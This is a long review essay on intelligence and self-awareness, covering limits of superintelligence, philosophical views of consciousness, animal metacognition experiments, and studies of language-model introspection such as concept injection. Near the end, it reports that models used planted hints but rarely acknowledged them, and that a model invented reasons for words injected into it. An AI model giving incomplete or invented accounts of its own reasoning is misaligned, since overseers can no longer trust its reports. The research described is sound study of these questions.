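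It is often hard to tell which advantage produced a result. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years before one of them did it with an AI, but the proof alone doesn't show whether the AI had better ideas than they did or tried far more of them.

### Where more intelligence helps less

Whether rapid growth in computing power produces rapid growth in ability depends on how ability scales with computing power. Suppose computing power grows tenfold a year. If each tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability, ability rises by that amount every year. If ability is proportional to computing power, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think that either relationship, or anything in between, is possible.

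Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that extra speed hardly helps. If each extra item doubles the work, a mind 10,000 times faster can handle only about thirteen more items in the same time. A better method may avoid this difficulty, as it did for the travelling salesman with thirty cities, but some problems may have no method that is both fast and exact. Machines often use good approximate answers instead.

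Unpredictable systems cause a similar difficulty. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about twenty days. A superintelligence could use the measurements better than people do, but it couldn't make up for missing ones. Economies and living bodies are also hard to predict, though acting on a system doesn't always require predicting it. For example, a doctor can vaccinate a child without knowing which infections the child would have caught.

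Experiments take time, however fast the experimenter thinks. If a project needs nine months of thought and three months of growing cells, instant thought would make it only four times faster. Genewein and colleagues reply that better researchers would choose better hypotheses and need fewer experiments. Simulations can replace some experiments, but only when people already understand the system well enough to simulate it.

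Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at their traditional rate. Training that many people took decades. If AI systems could do the same research, and effective computing power kept growing tenfold a year, their number could rise 18-fold in about fifteen months at the same cost. This is a strong reply to the extent that thinking limits progress, but extra researchers still have to wait for their experiments.

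The same report describes a possible "abstraction barrier": today's models learn mostly from ideas people have already put into words, and may be unable to form basic new concepts from raw observation. A model trained only on science from before Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity, however much it read. But no single person of that time could have either. The theory took many people more than two centuries of argument and observation, and nobody has given a large group of AI systems comparable time and instruments. The thought experiment therefore gives more reason to doubt that reading alone is enough than to doubt that machines can form new concepts.

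Some tasks have a ceiling. In 2007 a computer program reached perfect play in draughts, so no mind, however intelligent, can do better than it against a perfect opponent. Play in chess hasn't reached its ceiling. By 2020 the best program had a rating of 3,558, which is 676 points above Magnus Carlsen's record. Ratings for people and programs come from different lists and are only roughly comparable, but a lead of that size would mean scoring about 98% against him. It is also about a third of the distance in rating points from a beginner to Carlsen.

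Small advantages can matter a lot in a contest. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* gives the example of the Spanish conquistadors, who defeated much larger societies with brains no different from their opponents'. Disease and local allies also helped them, so their victories are weak evidence about what intelligence alone can do. Even so, a mind only slightly better than humans at predicting the weather, and no better than a perfect player at draughts, could win almost every contest that rewards looking further ahead.

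## Three views of what self-awareness is for

Elo ratings and most benchmark scores measure what a person or program achieves, not what it knows about itself. Some philosophers and psychologists think high achievement depends on self-awareness, because a mind that acts in the world has to keep track of itself. Others think a system could exceed human intelligence without feeling anything. Still others think conscious self-awareness is useless to a mind, or even slows it down. These views conflict less than they seem, because "self-awareness" can mean monitoring one's own thinking, having subjective experience or being conscious of one's own thoughts.

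### Keeping track of oneself

Plans are partly predictions about the planner, so someone who misjudges his own abilities will plan badly however well he knows the rest of the world. A waiter carrying a tray through a crowd has to know how much room he and the tray take up. If he also knows that he forgets long orders, he writes them down.

The psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens gave the best-known account of this kind of self-knowledge in 1990. They divided thinking into two levels. The lower level does the task, such as memorising French words, and the upper level holds a simplified model of how the task is going. They called the flow of information up to the model monitoring, and the flow of instructions back down control. A student is monitoring when she judges that she knows *chien* but not *écureuil*, and exercising control when she spends the next ten minutes on *écureuil*.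 This only helps if the model is roughly accurate. If she mistakes a word that looks familiar for one she knows, she will stop studying too soon. The account doesn't require the upper level to have conscious experience, and engineers can build both flows into a program.

Some philosophers have made the stronger claim that reasoning requires self-awareness. Rosenthal (2008) describes and rejects two versions of this claim in *Consciousness and its function*. David Armstrong held that solving a problem means comparing possible responses, and that people can't know what to think next unless they are aware of what they are thinking now. Sydney Shoemaker argued that beliefs and desires give people reasons to act, but not to change those same beliefs and desires. Suppose a woman believes that a shop closes at six, then sees customers inside at seven. On Shoemaker's view, she can revise her belief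 rationally only if she has beliefs about her beliefs, such as the belief that two of them conflict.

Rosenthal replies that a person can resolve such conflicts without thinking about her beliefs. What she sees has stronger links to the rest of what she believes, so she drops the old belief. This is a good answer for conflicts, but it doesn't cover ignorance. If she has no idea when the shop closes, none of her beliefs clash, and she will look up the time only if something in her registers that she doesn't know it.

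In global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988, the role of consciousness is to share information across the brain. The brain runs many specialised processes at once, most of them unconsciously, and on this theory information becomes conscious when it is available to all of them. Someone who smells smoke can remember the pan on the stove, plan a way out and shout a warning because memory, planning and speech all have the same information. This would help with Tooby's problem of how specialised programs work together. The theory explains why sharing information widely is useful, but self-awareness is involved only when some of that information is about the system itself, such as how unsure it is, rather than about something external like smoke.

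One can also define intelligence to include self-awareness, as Rosenbloom does for "full-spectrum" intelligence but not for the two simpler kinds. However, including it in the definition doesn't show how much it contributes.

### Intelligence without felt experience

Legg and Hutter define intelligence in terms of actions, observations and rewards, not experience. Two agents that behave identically in every environment get the same score, even if one feels pain and pleasure and the other feels nothing. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth adopts this definition and concludes that intelligence, which concerns what a system does, is conceptually distinct from consciousness. An ant that learns its way home across a desert arguably shows some intelligence, whether or not it feels anything. Seth points out that Turing separated the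 two in 1950, when he wrote that people could ask whether machines think without first solving the mysteries of consciousness.

Two properties can differ in concept and still almost always occur together, as having a heart and having kidneys do in animals. Seth accepts that intelligence and consciousness don't seem to be independent in practice. Consciousness may be useful, or even necessary, for some forms of intelligence, and some experiences require intelligence. For example, a creature can probably feel disappointed without much reasoning, but to feel regret it has to compare what it did with what it could have done.

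Seth thinks people expect intelligent machines to be conscious largely because of psychological biases. People know that they are conscious and think of themselves as intelligent and special, so they assume that intelligence and consciousness go together. They then project human qualities onto anything that uses language well. For instance, people say that language models "hallucinate" when they make things up. Seth prefers "confabulate", because hallucination is a kind of experience. These biases may well explain why the belief is popular, but they don't show that it is false.

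Seth's positive reason for separating intelligence from consciousness is biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious. Some biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, depend on particular materials, and a computer that simulates digestion doesn't digest anything. If consciousness is like digestion in this respect, a conventional computer could become extremely intelligent without having any experience. Seth offers this as a reason to doubt that machines can be conscious, not as proof that they can't be. In the commentary *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth considers may not be unique to living systems.

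In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was a 90% chance that a computer could in principle have experiences. 89% thought it unlikely that such a computer would arrive before artificial general intelligence. Caviola and Saad warn that the second result may only reflect confidence that general intelligence is coming soon, and that their sample probably includes too many people who take conscious computers seriously. The survey is therefore weak evidence about whether intelligence needs experience.

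Even if intelligence doesn't need experience, it may still need self-monitoring, which a machine could do without feeling anything.

### Huxley's steam whistle

In 1874 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley gave an address called *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*. He compared the consciousness of animals to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine produces but which has no influence on its machinery. According to a Spectator report that November, he went on to say the same of human consciousness. On this view, when a man burns his hand and pulls it away, his nerves and brain cause both the pain and the movement, but the pain doesn't cause the movement.

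An obvious difficulty is that people talk about their experiences. If consciousness has no effects, then the pain didn't cause the man to say that it hurt, and Huxley's own consciousness didn't help cause him to write about consciousness. This is very hard to believe, though it is not a contradiction.

Rosenthal's position avoids the difficulty because it is more modest. He accepts that being awake and thinking are useful, but argues that the additional effects of a thought's being conscious are too small and varied to bring any steady benefit. On his theory, a thought is conscious when the person also has a second thought that they are having the first. The thought that it is raining can make someone pick up an umbrella because of what it is about, whether or not they notice themselves thinking it.

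Some of Rosenthal's evidence comes from experiments by Benjamin Libet and later by Patrick Haggard, in which people decided when to make a simple movement. Brain activity that led to the movement began well before they were conscious of deciding. Rosenthal infers that a decision becomes conscious only after it occurs, and speculates that the same is true of each thought in a chain of reasoning. But he grants that the timing of thoughts is harder to test, and deciding when to move a finger is very different from choosing a career.

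He also relies on a 2006 study by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues, in which consumers made better complex choices when they hadn't deliberated consciously. But *On making the right choice* (2015), which combined a review of earlier experiments with a large replication attempt, found no reliable evidence that a period of distraction leads to better decisions than deliberation.

Conscious thought clearly does better at some tasks, such as adding up long columns of figures. Rosenthal thinks this is because people learn the rules of arithmetic in words, and putting a thought into words makes it both more effective and conscious. *Consciousness and memory* (1992), a reply to one of his earlier papers, argues that conscious thought gains access to planning, language and memories of past events. He could answer that these abilities help and consciousness merely accompanies them. But if consciousness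 and these abilities always occur together in people, no experiment on people can show which one improves performance.

Rosenthal suggests that so many human thoughts are conscious as a by-product of how people came to understand one another. Early people may have explained one another's speech by supposing that thoughts lay behind it, then explained their own speech the same way until doing so became automatic. Understanding one another this way is useful, but in his view being immediately aware of one's own thoughts adds no further benefit.

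Metacognition could still be useful if his argument is right. He allows that a monitoring process might register that one belief conflicts with others, and suggest a correction, without representing that the person *has* the belief. On his theory, such monitoring wouldn't make the belief conscious. A mind could therefore have the two levels that Nelson and Narens described even if conscious thoughts were no more useful than unconscious ones.

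### Self-awareness as a burden

One view is that self-awareness uses up some of a mind's resources and leaves it worse off. The best-known statement of this idea is *Blindsight* (2006), a science-fiction novel by the marine biologist Peter Watts. A crew from Earth meets aliens called scramblers, which are highly intelligent but have no self-awareness. The main spokesman for the view that humans are worse off for having it is a member of the crew who is a vampire. On this view, a brain that models its own modelling "bogs itself down with endless recursion" and takes too long to react when a lion leaps out of the grass. People in pain become so fixed on the pain that they miss other threats, and pianists play worse if they think about their fingers.

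Another character objects that natural selection would have removed anything so wasteful. The reply is that a trait only has to be better than the competition, and that humans are like flightless birds on a remote island that have never met a real competitor. This could be true, but it only explains how a wasteful trait might survive, and isn't evidence that self-awareness is wasteful. Watts is more cautious in the novel's *Notes and References*. He says that self-awareness is slower and uses more resources than unconscious processing, but calls the book a thought experiment and hopes the objection is right. He also cites the Dijksterhuis study as timely support.

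The pianist had to notice her wrong notes while she was learning, so she is a better example of when to stop self-monitoring than of why it is useless. Watts's narrator anticipates this objection and answers that machines already learn without consciousness. They do, but usually because a training program measures their errors for them.

Another of the novel's examples instead shows how valuable an unconscious self-model is. A man who has lost the unconscious sense of where his limbs are has to watch his feet at every step and lurches across the room. Watts uses him to show how little consciousness can do alone, but the man has also lost a working model of his own body. The scramblers seem to need a self-model too. Near the end, two of them appear to flee and the crew shoots both, but one was probably already a corpse, and a live scrambler is still hiding in the wreckage. To plan this trick,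 a creature would have to keep track of where it was and whether anyone could see it. Watts says that no circuitry monitors the scramblers' thinking, but their behaviour would be easier to explain if some did.

### What each view predicts

Suppose engineers could remove a system's self-monitoring, or add it to a system that had none, and leave its other abilities as they were. The views then predict different things:

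| View | Self-monitoring removed | Self-monitoring added |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness is part of high intelligence | Worse planning, more uncorrected errors and more guessing | Improvement in all three, if the monitoring is accurate |
| Intelligence and experience are separable | Performance may change, but this doesn't show whether experience has | A more capable system need not feel anything |
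| Consciousness of one's thoughts is idle | Little change if only that consciousness goes | Little gain from making thoughts conscious |
| Self-awareness is a burden | Faster and no less capable | Slower and more easily distracted |

Only the predictions in the top and bottom rows clearly disagree about performance, and each could be right about different tasks. Suppose a system answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, where a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and a skipped one scores zero. Without monitoring, it answers everything and scores 40. Monitoring lets it skip the 30 answers it is least sure of. If 22 of those would have been wrong and 8 right, it scores 54, from 62 right answers and 8 wrong ones.

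But monitoring takes time. If it uses a tenth of the time available, the system gets through only 90 questions and scores about 49, which is still better than without monitoring. If it uses a third, the score falls to 36. And if wrong answers carry no penalty, skipping questions lowers the score from 70 to 62 even when monitoring takes no time. Self-monitoring should therefore help most where mistakes do serious harm and there is time to think, and least where the system must respond immediately.

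A fair test of self-monitoring also needs a comparison system that does the same amount of extra processing but does not use it to monitor itself. Otherwise, an improvement might come from the extra processing alone.

The experiment wouldn't settle whether felt experience is useful. If Seth is right that feeling depends on being alive, adding self-monitoring to an ordinary computer could make it much more capable without making it feel anything. On Rosenthal's theory, giving a system thoughts about its existing thoughts could make the existing ones conscious while hardly changing what the system can do.

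## What self-awareness does in humans and other animals

Researchers cannot remove every kind of self-awareness from an animal without changing the rest of its mind, but they can test for particular kinds. They can use a mirror to test whether an animal recognises its own body, and give it a task it can choose to skip to test whether it keeps track of what it knows. In rats, and in some people with brain damage, researchers have come close to studying an ability without the self-monitoring that normally accompanies it.

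### The mark test

In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup put a full-length mirror outside chimpanzees' cages for ten days. As Gallup, Anderson and Shillito recount in *The Mirror Test*, the chimpanzees first treated the reflection as another chimpanzee. After a few days they began using it to groom parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and put an odourless red dye above one eye and on the opposite ear. When they woke, they rarely touched the marks until the mirror came back. Then they touched the marks while looking at their reflections, and some sniffed their fingers. Macaques of three species never did this, even after three weeks with a mirror.

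In later experiments, monkeys that ignored marks on their faces did touch marks on the wrist or belly, which they could see directly, so the macaques' failure wasn't simply a lack of interest in marks. Some children pass a similar test at about 18 months, and most pass by age two.

Failing is still much weaker evidence than passing. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022) report in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* that about 40% of 97 chimpanzees passed. The other 60% may just not care about a harmless spot, so their failure doesn't show that they lack a sense of self. Gorillas usually fail, perhaps because they avoid looking at one another's faces. Dogs ignore mirrors but take more interest in their own urine when someone has changed its smell.

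Passing the mirror test is poor evidence that an animal knows anything about minds, including its own. Gallup and colleagues, however, think an animal that recognises itself can use its own experience to work out what others want or know, as a person does when holding a door for someone carrying a big box. Toddlers who recognise themselves are more likely to comfort their mothers, but many other abilities appear at around that age. Kohda and colleagues point out that children pass the test long before they understand that other people can have false beliefs. Some adults with brain damage can't recognise themselves in a mirror but still understand other minds.

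### A fish that passes

The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites off larger fish, so it is good at spotting small dark dots on skin. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues injected a brown dot of plastic under the throat skin of four wrasse, which could see the dot only in a mirror. Three of the four scraped their throats on a rock or the tank floor after looking at their reflections.

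In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019), the primatologist Frans de Waal doubted that this was self-recognition. The injection might have irritated the fish, and irritation can help an animal connect a reflection with its body. Rhesus monkeys fail the ordinary mark test but use a mirror to groom around a head implant that probably hurts. He also noted that many fish scrape themselves anyway, whereas chimpanzees use mirrors to inspect their teeth and injuries on their backs.

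Kohda and colleagues answered these doubts with new experiments:

| Condition | Fish | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brown mark, mirror covered | 14 | None scraped its throat |
| Brown mark, mirror visible | 14 | All scraped |
| Blue or green mark, mirror visible | 6 | None scraped |
| Brown mark injected deeper | 6 | Similar scraping with and without a mirror |
| Brown mark, with a marked neighbour behind glass | 6 | None scraped |
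| Brown mark, no earlier experience of mirrors | 9 | Five scraped within two hours |

The blue and green marks were injected in the same way as the brown ones but didn't prompt the same response, so neither irritation nor the sight of just any spot can explain it. Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?* reports Gallup's rival explanation, that the wrasse might be signalling to what it takes for another fish, urging it to remove a parasite. If so, it should also have signalled to a real fish with a brown spot, but it didn't. Only six fish took this test, but together the results make it likely that a wrasse connects the reflection with its own throat. They also show how easily the mark test can miss an ability, since researchers who had used only blue dots would have recorded a failure.

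Matching one's own movements with those in the mirror might be enough to make that connection. To test this, Kohda's group used photographs, which don't move. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025) reports that fish with mirror experience attacked photographs of strangers but not of themselves. They also didn't attack a composite picture of their own face on a stranger's body. They scraped their own throats when they saw a photograph of themselves with a brown dot added to the throat, but not when they saw a stranger's photograph with the same dot.

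The photographs are good evidence that the fish store an image of their own faces and connect it with their bodies. The 2025 review also credits them with "private self-awareness", a term it takes from the psychologist Alain Morin for awareness of one's own emotions, goals and other inner states. But a fish's face is visible to other fish, and remembering what it looks like doesn't require awareness of any inner state.

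Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, marked nine fish that had never seen a mirror. Seven first attacked the reflection. All nine then made movements that seemed to test whether the image copied them. Six scraped their throats within two hours, always after this testing had ended, and the fastest took about half an hour. Sogawa and colleagues infer that the fish were already self-aware before they met the mirror, and consider it improbable that they learned fast instead. Fast learning seems more plausible than that, because an image that copies every movement gives a fish many chances to learn in half an hour. Three years earlier, the same group had said that similar results from fish new to mirrors could count for or against self-recognition.

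Two of four beluga whales at the New York Aquarium used a mirror to examine themselves, and one of these two passed a mark test (Reiss 2026, *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*). Octopuses can locate an object from its reflection alone (Bradford 2026, *Crabs can’t hide from an octopus with a mirror*). The 2025 wrasse review suggests that animals able to use a mirror in this way already recognise themselves, but it also describes marmosets as a counterexample. They learned to find hidden food with a mirror, but when researchers dabbed chocolate on them, they tried to eat it off the reflection.

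Gallup accepts self-awareness as proven only in chimpanzees, orangutans and humans, while Kohda's group suspects that the early ancestors of all vertebrates were self-aware. De Waal thinks self-awareness comes in degrees and that every animal needs some of it. A monkey, for example, has to judge whether a branch will bear its weight. His view fits the evidence best. A wrasse that recognises its own throat can try to remove a parasite it would otherwise miss, which is a real but narrow benefit.

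### Monkeys that can decline a test

The first experiments on animal metacognition gave animals a way to avoid hard questions. In 1995 J. David Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle when it heard a tone of 2,100 hertz and another when the tone was lower. They then added a third paddle, which replaced the question with a very easy one. The dolphin rarely pressed it after low tones and pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 hertz, where it made most of its mistakes.

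In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, Robert Hampton explains why this isn't proof that the dolphin monitored its own uncertainty. The dolphin had often gone unrewarded on tones just below 2,100 hertz, so it could have learned to avoid them, as it might learn to avoid a food that made it ill. An observer with the same information could have predicted its choices, so they are not evidence that it had privileged access to its own mental states.

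Smith's group also gave two rhesus monkeys a memory test, described in Discover's *monkeys show they know what they know*. The monkeys saw a series of images followed by a single one, and could answer "there", "not there" or "don't know". They tended to choose "don't know" for images from the middle of the series, which people also remember worst. But all three answers were available at once, so a monkey that wasn't strongly inclined towards either of the first two might have chosen the third by default, without assessing its memory.

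Hampton's own experiment, published in 2001, removed that difficulty by making monkeys decide whether to take a test before they saw it. A monkey looked at a picture, which then disappeared. After a delay, it could usually choose whether to take the test, but on some trials it had to. The test was to pick the original picture out of four. A right answer earned a peanut, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining earned a less tasty pellet.

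The monkeys declined more often after long delays, when they were more likely to have forgotten. This alone proves little, because anyone could observe the length of the delay. But they also did better on the tests they chose than on the ones they had to take, even when the delays were equally long. A monkey that used only the delay might decline half of the long-delay tests, but it couldn't pick out the ones it had forgotten, so its accuracy on the rest wouldn't improve. The monkeys must therefore have been using something that differed between trials with the same delay.

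The most obvious cue a monkey could use when deciding whether to decline a test is the strength of its memory. Hampton allows that it could also use other cues, such as an itch or a noise that distracted it while it was looking at the picture, since it could learn that such distractions lead to mistakes. He also ran trials with no picture, and the monkeys were more likely to decline these, even though they had nothing to forget and would not have known the answer even without a distraction.

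*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an Arctic fox that reviews this work, describes a later experiment by Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace in which monkeys bet on their answers. The monkeys saw six pictures and then had to pick out the one that reappeared among nine. After answering, they could take a small, safe reward or risk it for a large one. They took the risk more often when they were right. They could have used their own hesitation as a guide, because animals usually take longer over wrong answers. Hesitation can't explain Hampton's results, though, since his monkeys chose before they had anything to answer. By 2019 Hampton thought that some of the monkeys' metacognition appeared to depend on introspection. Results from pigeons have been much less consistent.

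### Confidence without a self

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2008 that even successful animals needn't represent their own minds, because the strengths of their beliefs and desires can guide behaviour directly. Suppose a monkey can take a memory test to win a peanut, which it values at 10, or settle for a pellet, which it values at 6. If a strong memory makes it expect to succeed nine times in ten, the test is worth 9 and it takes the test. If a weak memory makes it expect to succeed four times in ten, the test is worth only 4 and it takes the pellet. The monkey's memory affects its choice by changing how strongly it expects a peanut, without the monkey having any thought about its memory.

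This explanation is hard to rule out with behaviour alone, because a monkey that did think about its memory would make the same choices. On this explanation, the monkey still uses the strength of its memory, which an observer can't see, to choose well. Carruthers denies only that the monkey represents the memory as a memory. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) draw the same distinction in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, where they argue that a state isn't about another state merely because it varies with it.

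Also in 2008, Adam Kepecs and colleagues published evidence from the brains of rats. The rats smelled a mixture of two odours, went left or right to indicate which was stronger, and then waited for water. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, were more active when the mixture was close to half and half. Even when the mixture was the same, these neurons were more active if the rat had chosen wrongly, before it could find out that no water was coming. This suggests that their activity did not reflect only how hard the smell was to judge.

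So the rat's brain contained information about how reliable that particular choice was, as well as about the smell. This rules out Hampton's explanation for the dolphin, but not Carruthers's. Kepecs and colleagues showed that a simple calculation could produce the signal. The brain only has to compare the smell as it perceived it on that occasion with the boundary between "left" and "right", and treat a small distance as a sign of doubt, which requires no idea of a self.

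### What people do without knowing why

People can describe their thoughts in words, but their descriptions may be wrong. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, 52 shoppers chose which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

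In other experiments, Nisbett and Wilson found that people's accounts of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described. This suggests that both groups relied on common ideas about why people do things. By the definition of introspection used here, the shoppers weren't introspecting, though it probably felt to them as if they were.

The result is limited, partly because shoppers choosing among identical stockings had no good reason for their choice and may have invented one out of politeness. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people have private knowledge of what they are feeling, attending to and planning. Their evidence concerns reports of what caused a choice, and people may be much worse at those than at reporting a headache.

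Blindsight separates performance from self-knowledge more dramatically. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described D.B., a man who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation and said he saw nothing in a large area to his left. When they persuaded him to guess, he could point to lights in that area and tell an X from an O far better than chance. Another patient, T.N., lost the visual cortex on both sides of his brain but walked down a cluttered corridor without bumping into anything.

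A patient known as G.Y. had useful visual information but couldn't tell when to rely on it. The missing awareness might have helped him do so. In a 2007 study by Navindra Persaud and colleagues, he guessed whether a faint pattern had appeared in his blind area and then bet a large or a small sum on his answer. He was right about 70% of the time. At even odds, always betting the large sum would have earned him the most, but he bet it on only about half of his correct answers.

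Blindsight patients seem to lack both visual experience and insight into their vision, so we can't tell from their cases which of the two would help. The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that they may have faint conscious vision that they are reluctant to report. If he is right, blindsight still shows that people can be accurate without being confident, but it is much weaker evidence for unconscious sight.

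### Measuring insight separately from accuracy

A person can be accurate without knowing which of her answers are right. Suppose two people each answer 100 questions and mark each answer "sure" or "unsure":

| | Sure, right | Sure, wrong | Unsure, right | Unsure, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 55 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Tom | 42 | 18 | 28 | 12 |

Suppose Maria and Tom each answer 100 questions, get 70 right, and feel sure of 60 answers. Maria is right on 92% of the answers she is sure of and 38% of the others. Tom is right on 70% of each, so his confidence doesn't indicate which of his answers are right. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, skipping the unsure ones raises Maria's score from 40 to 50 but lowers Tom's from 40 to 24. Inaccurate self-monitoring can therefore be worse than none.

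In 2014 Stephen Fleming and Hakwan Lau set out how to measure this kind of insight, which they call metacognitive sensitivity. A good measure must separate it from overconfidence, because someone who is sure of nearly everything may still be more sure of her right answers than of her wrong ones. It must also account for the task's difficulty, because clearer evidence makes it easier both to answer and to judge one's answers.

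The usual method starts from *d′*, a measure of how well a person tells two kinds of stimulus apart. Researchers then estimate the *d′* that would produce the person's confidence ratings if the person had used all the evidence in making them, and call this value meta-*d′*. If *d′* is 2 and meta-*d′* is 1, the ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′* is 0.5, and much of the information that guided the answers is not reflected in the confidence ratings. A ratio near 1 means little has been lost, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Carruthers because, as Singh and colleagues note, confidence can track accuracy without any representation of one's own thoughts.

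Whether intelligent people have more of this insight depends partly on what one measures. In 2006 Marcel Veenman and colleagues, who study how students plan and check their work, reported that on average across their studies, intelligence alone accounted for 10% of the differences in learning, metacognitive skill alone for 17%, and the two jointly for another 20%. Those figures imply a correlation of about 0.4 between intelligence and metacognitive skill. But some overlap is unavoidable, because planning and checking are part of solving problems well. A larger analysis of 149 samples by Kazuhiro Ohtani and Tetsuya Hisasaka in 2018 found that metacognition still predicted academic performance after allowing for intelligence, though only weakly.

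People who perform equally well on a task can still differ in the kind of insight Fleming measures. In a 2010 study, he and his colleagues adjusted the difficulty of a visual task until each of 32 people was right about 71% of the time. Some were still much better than others at judging whether their own answers were right. A correlation between this measure and intelligence would be more informative than Veenman's, because it couldn't arise simply from more intelligent people getting more answers right.

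### When self-monitoring improves performance

Kepecs's group later ran something close to the removal experiment, in a 2014 study led by Armin Lak. Rats judged odours as before, but water for a correct choice came after an unpredictable delay, and a rat that suspected a mistake could leave early and start another trial. Normally the rats waited longer after correct choices. When the researchers temporarily silenced the orbitofrontal cortex with a drug, and with it the confidence signal, the rats judged the odours just as accurately, but their waiting times were a much poorer guide to whether they had chosen correctly.

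Self-monitoring is useful to monkeys and people when they can act on a doubt, such as by skipping, checking or asking for help. Being able to decline a test didn't help Hampton's monkeys remember more pictures, but it let them waste fewer chances of a reward. In 2006 Nate Kornell and Janet Metcalfe let people choose which items to study again. Those who then restudied the items they had chosen learned more than those who had to restudy the others. Both groups studied again, so the benefit came from knowing what to study and not from extra work.

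Self-awareness can also interfere with a skill, as in Watts's example of the pianist who thinks about her fingers. In 2002 Sian Beilock and colleagues asked experienced golfers to putt while paying attention to their swing, or while listening for a particular tone. They putted less accurately when they paid attention to their swing. In a second experiment, footballers dribbled a ball through a row of cones. Skilled players were slower with their stronger foot when they monitored which side of it touched the ball, but beginners were faster.

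## Whether language models know their own internal states

The shoppers who chose between identical stockings explained their choices with common ideas about why people buy things. A language model can explain its own behaviour in the same way, because it has learned from a vast amount of text in which people describe their thoughts and feelings. It can convincingly describe an inner state whether or not it is in that state. Even a true statement about itself may not come from introspection. For example, a chatbot that correctly calls itself a language model probably does so because its developers trained it to give that answer.

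*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a less obvious case involving temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects a language model's choice of each word. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. But when someone asks for a "factual" sentence, the model generally reports a low temperature, which suggests that it judges by the style of the text, as any reader could. Models also leave things out when they explain their reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer to a question, and the models used the hints but acknowledged this in only a minority of cases.

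To show that a report depends on a model's inner state, researchers have to change that state and leave the text alone.

### Concept injection

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which it updates in dozens of stages called layers. These numbers are its internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study that Anthropic first published in October 2025, changed them directly. The method, called concept injection, has four steps:

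1. Ask the model to talk about bread, record its activity, and subtract its average activity for other words. The difference is a pattern for bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activity and will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. On the injection trials, add the pattern for bread to the model's activity from just before the question until the end of the answer.

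If the activity were only three numbers, the word "bread" might give (5, 2, 7) and the average word (4, 2, 3). The pattern would be the difference, (1, 0, 4), and injecting it at a strength of 2 would add (2, 0, 8). The model receives the same text with or without the injection.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it might have inferred the injection from an odd word in its own answer. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Weak injections often had no effect, and very strong ones made the answers incoherent. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

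Opus 4 did about as well as Opus 4.1, and seven other Claude models did worse. Among those seven, the more capable ones weren't consistently better. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to refuse fewer requests often reported injections that hadn't happened. Models not trained as assistants did no better than chance.

To test whether injecting a pattern simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. It did not say yes more often. But the original result depends on explaining the experiment to the model first. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the concept.

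### Intention and control

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model can tell what it meant to say. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then wrote an unrelated answer for it, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model more often claimed it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason. Injecting the pattern only after the word appeared didn't have this effect.

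This is good evidence that the model's answer depended partly on its earlier activity, which nobody could have inferred from the conversation. It also shows how easily a model can combine real access to a past state with an invented explanation of it. The effect was strongest at a different layer from the one that was best for detecting injections, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

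Lindsey also asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In every model he tested, the model's internal activity resembled the pattern for that word more closely when he told it to think about the word than when he told it not to. Most models showed some of the pattern even when told not to think about the word. Lindsey accepts that such control may not require introspection, since a model could use the same mechanisms that prepare it to talk about a topic.

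### Privileged access and second-order computation

In May 2026, Singh and colleagues set out two conditions for a test of introspection. The first is privileged access, which means that nobody should be able to pass the test using only the text the model received. The second is second-order computation, which means that the report must come from a representation *about* the model's own states. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activity exceeded some threshold would detect many injections, but nothing in it would represent the activity as its own.

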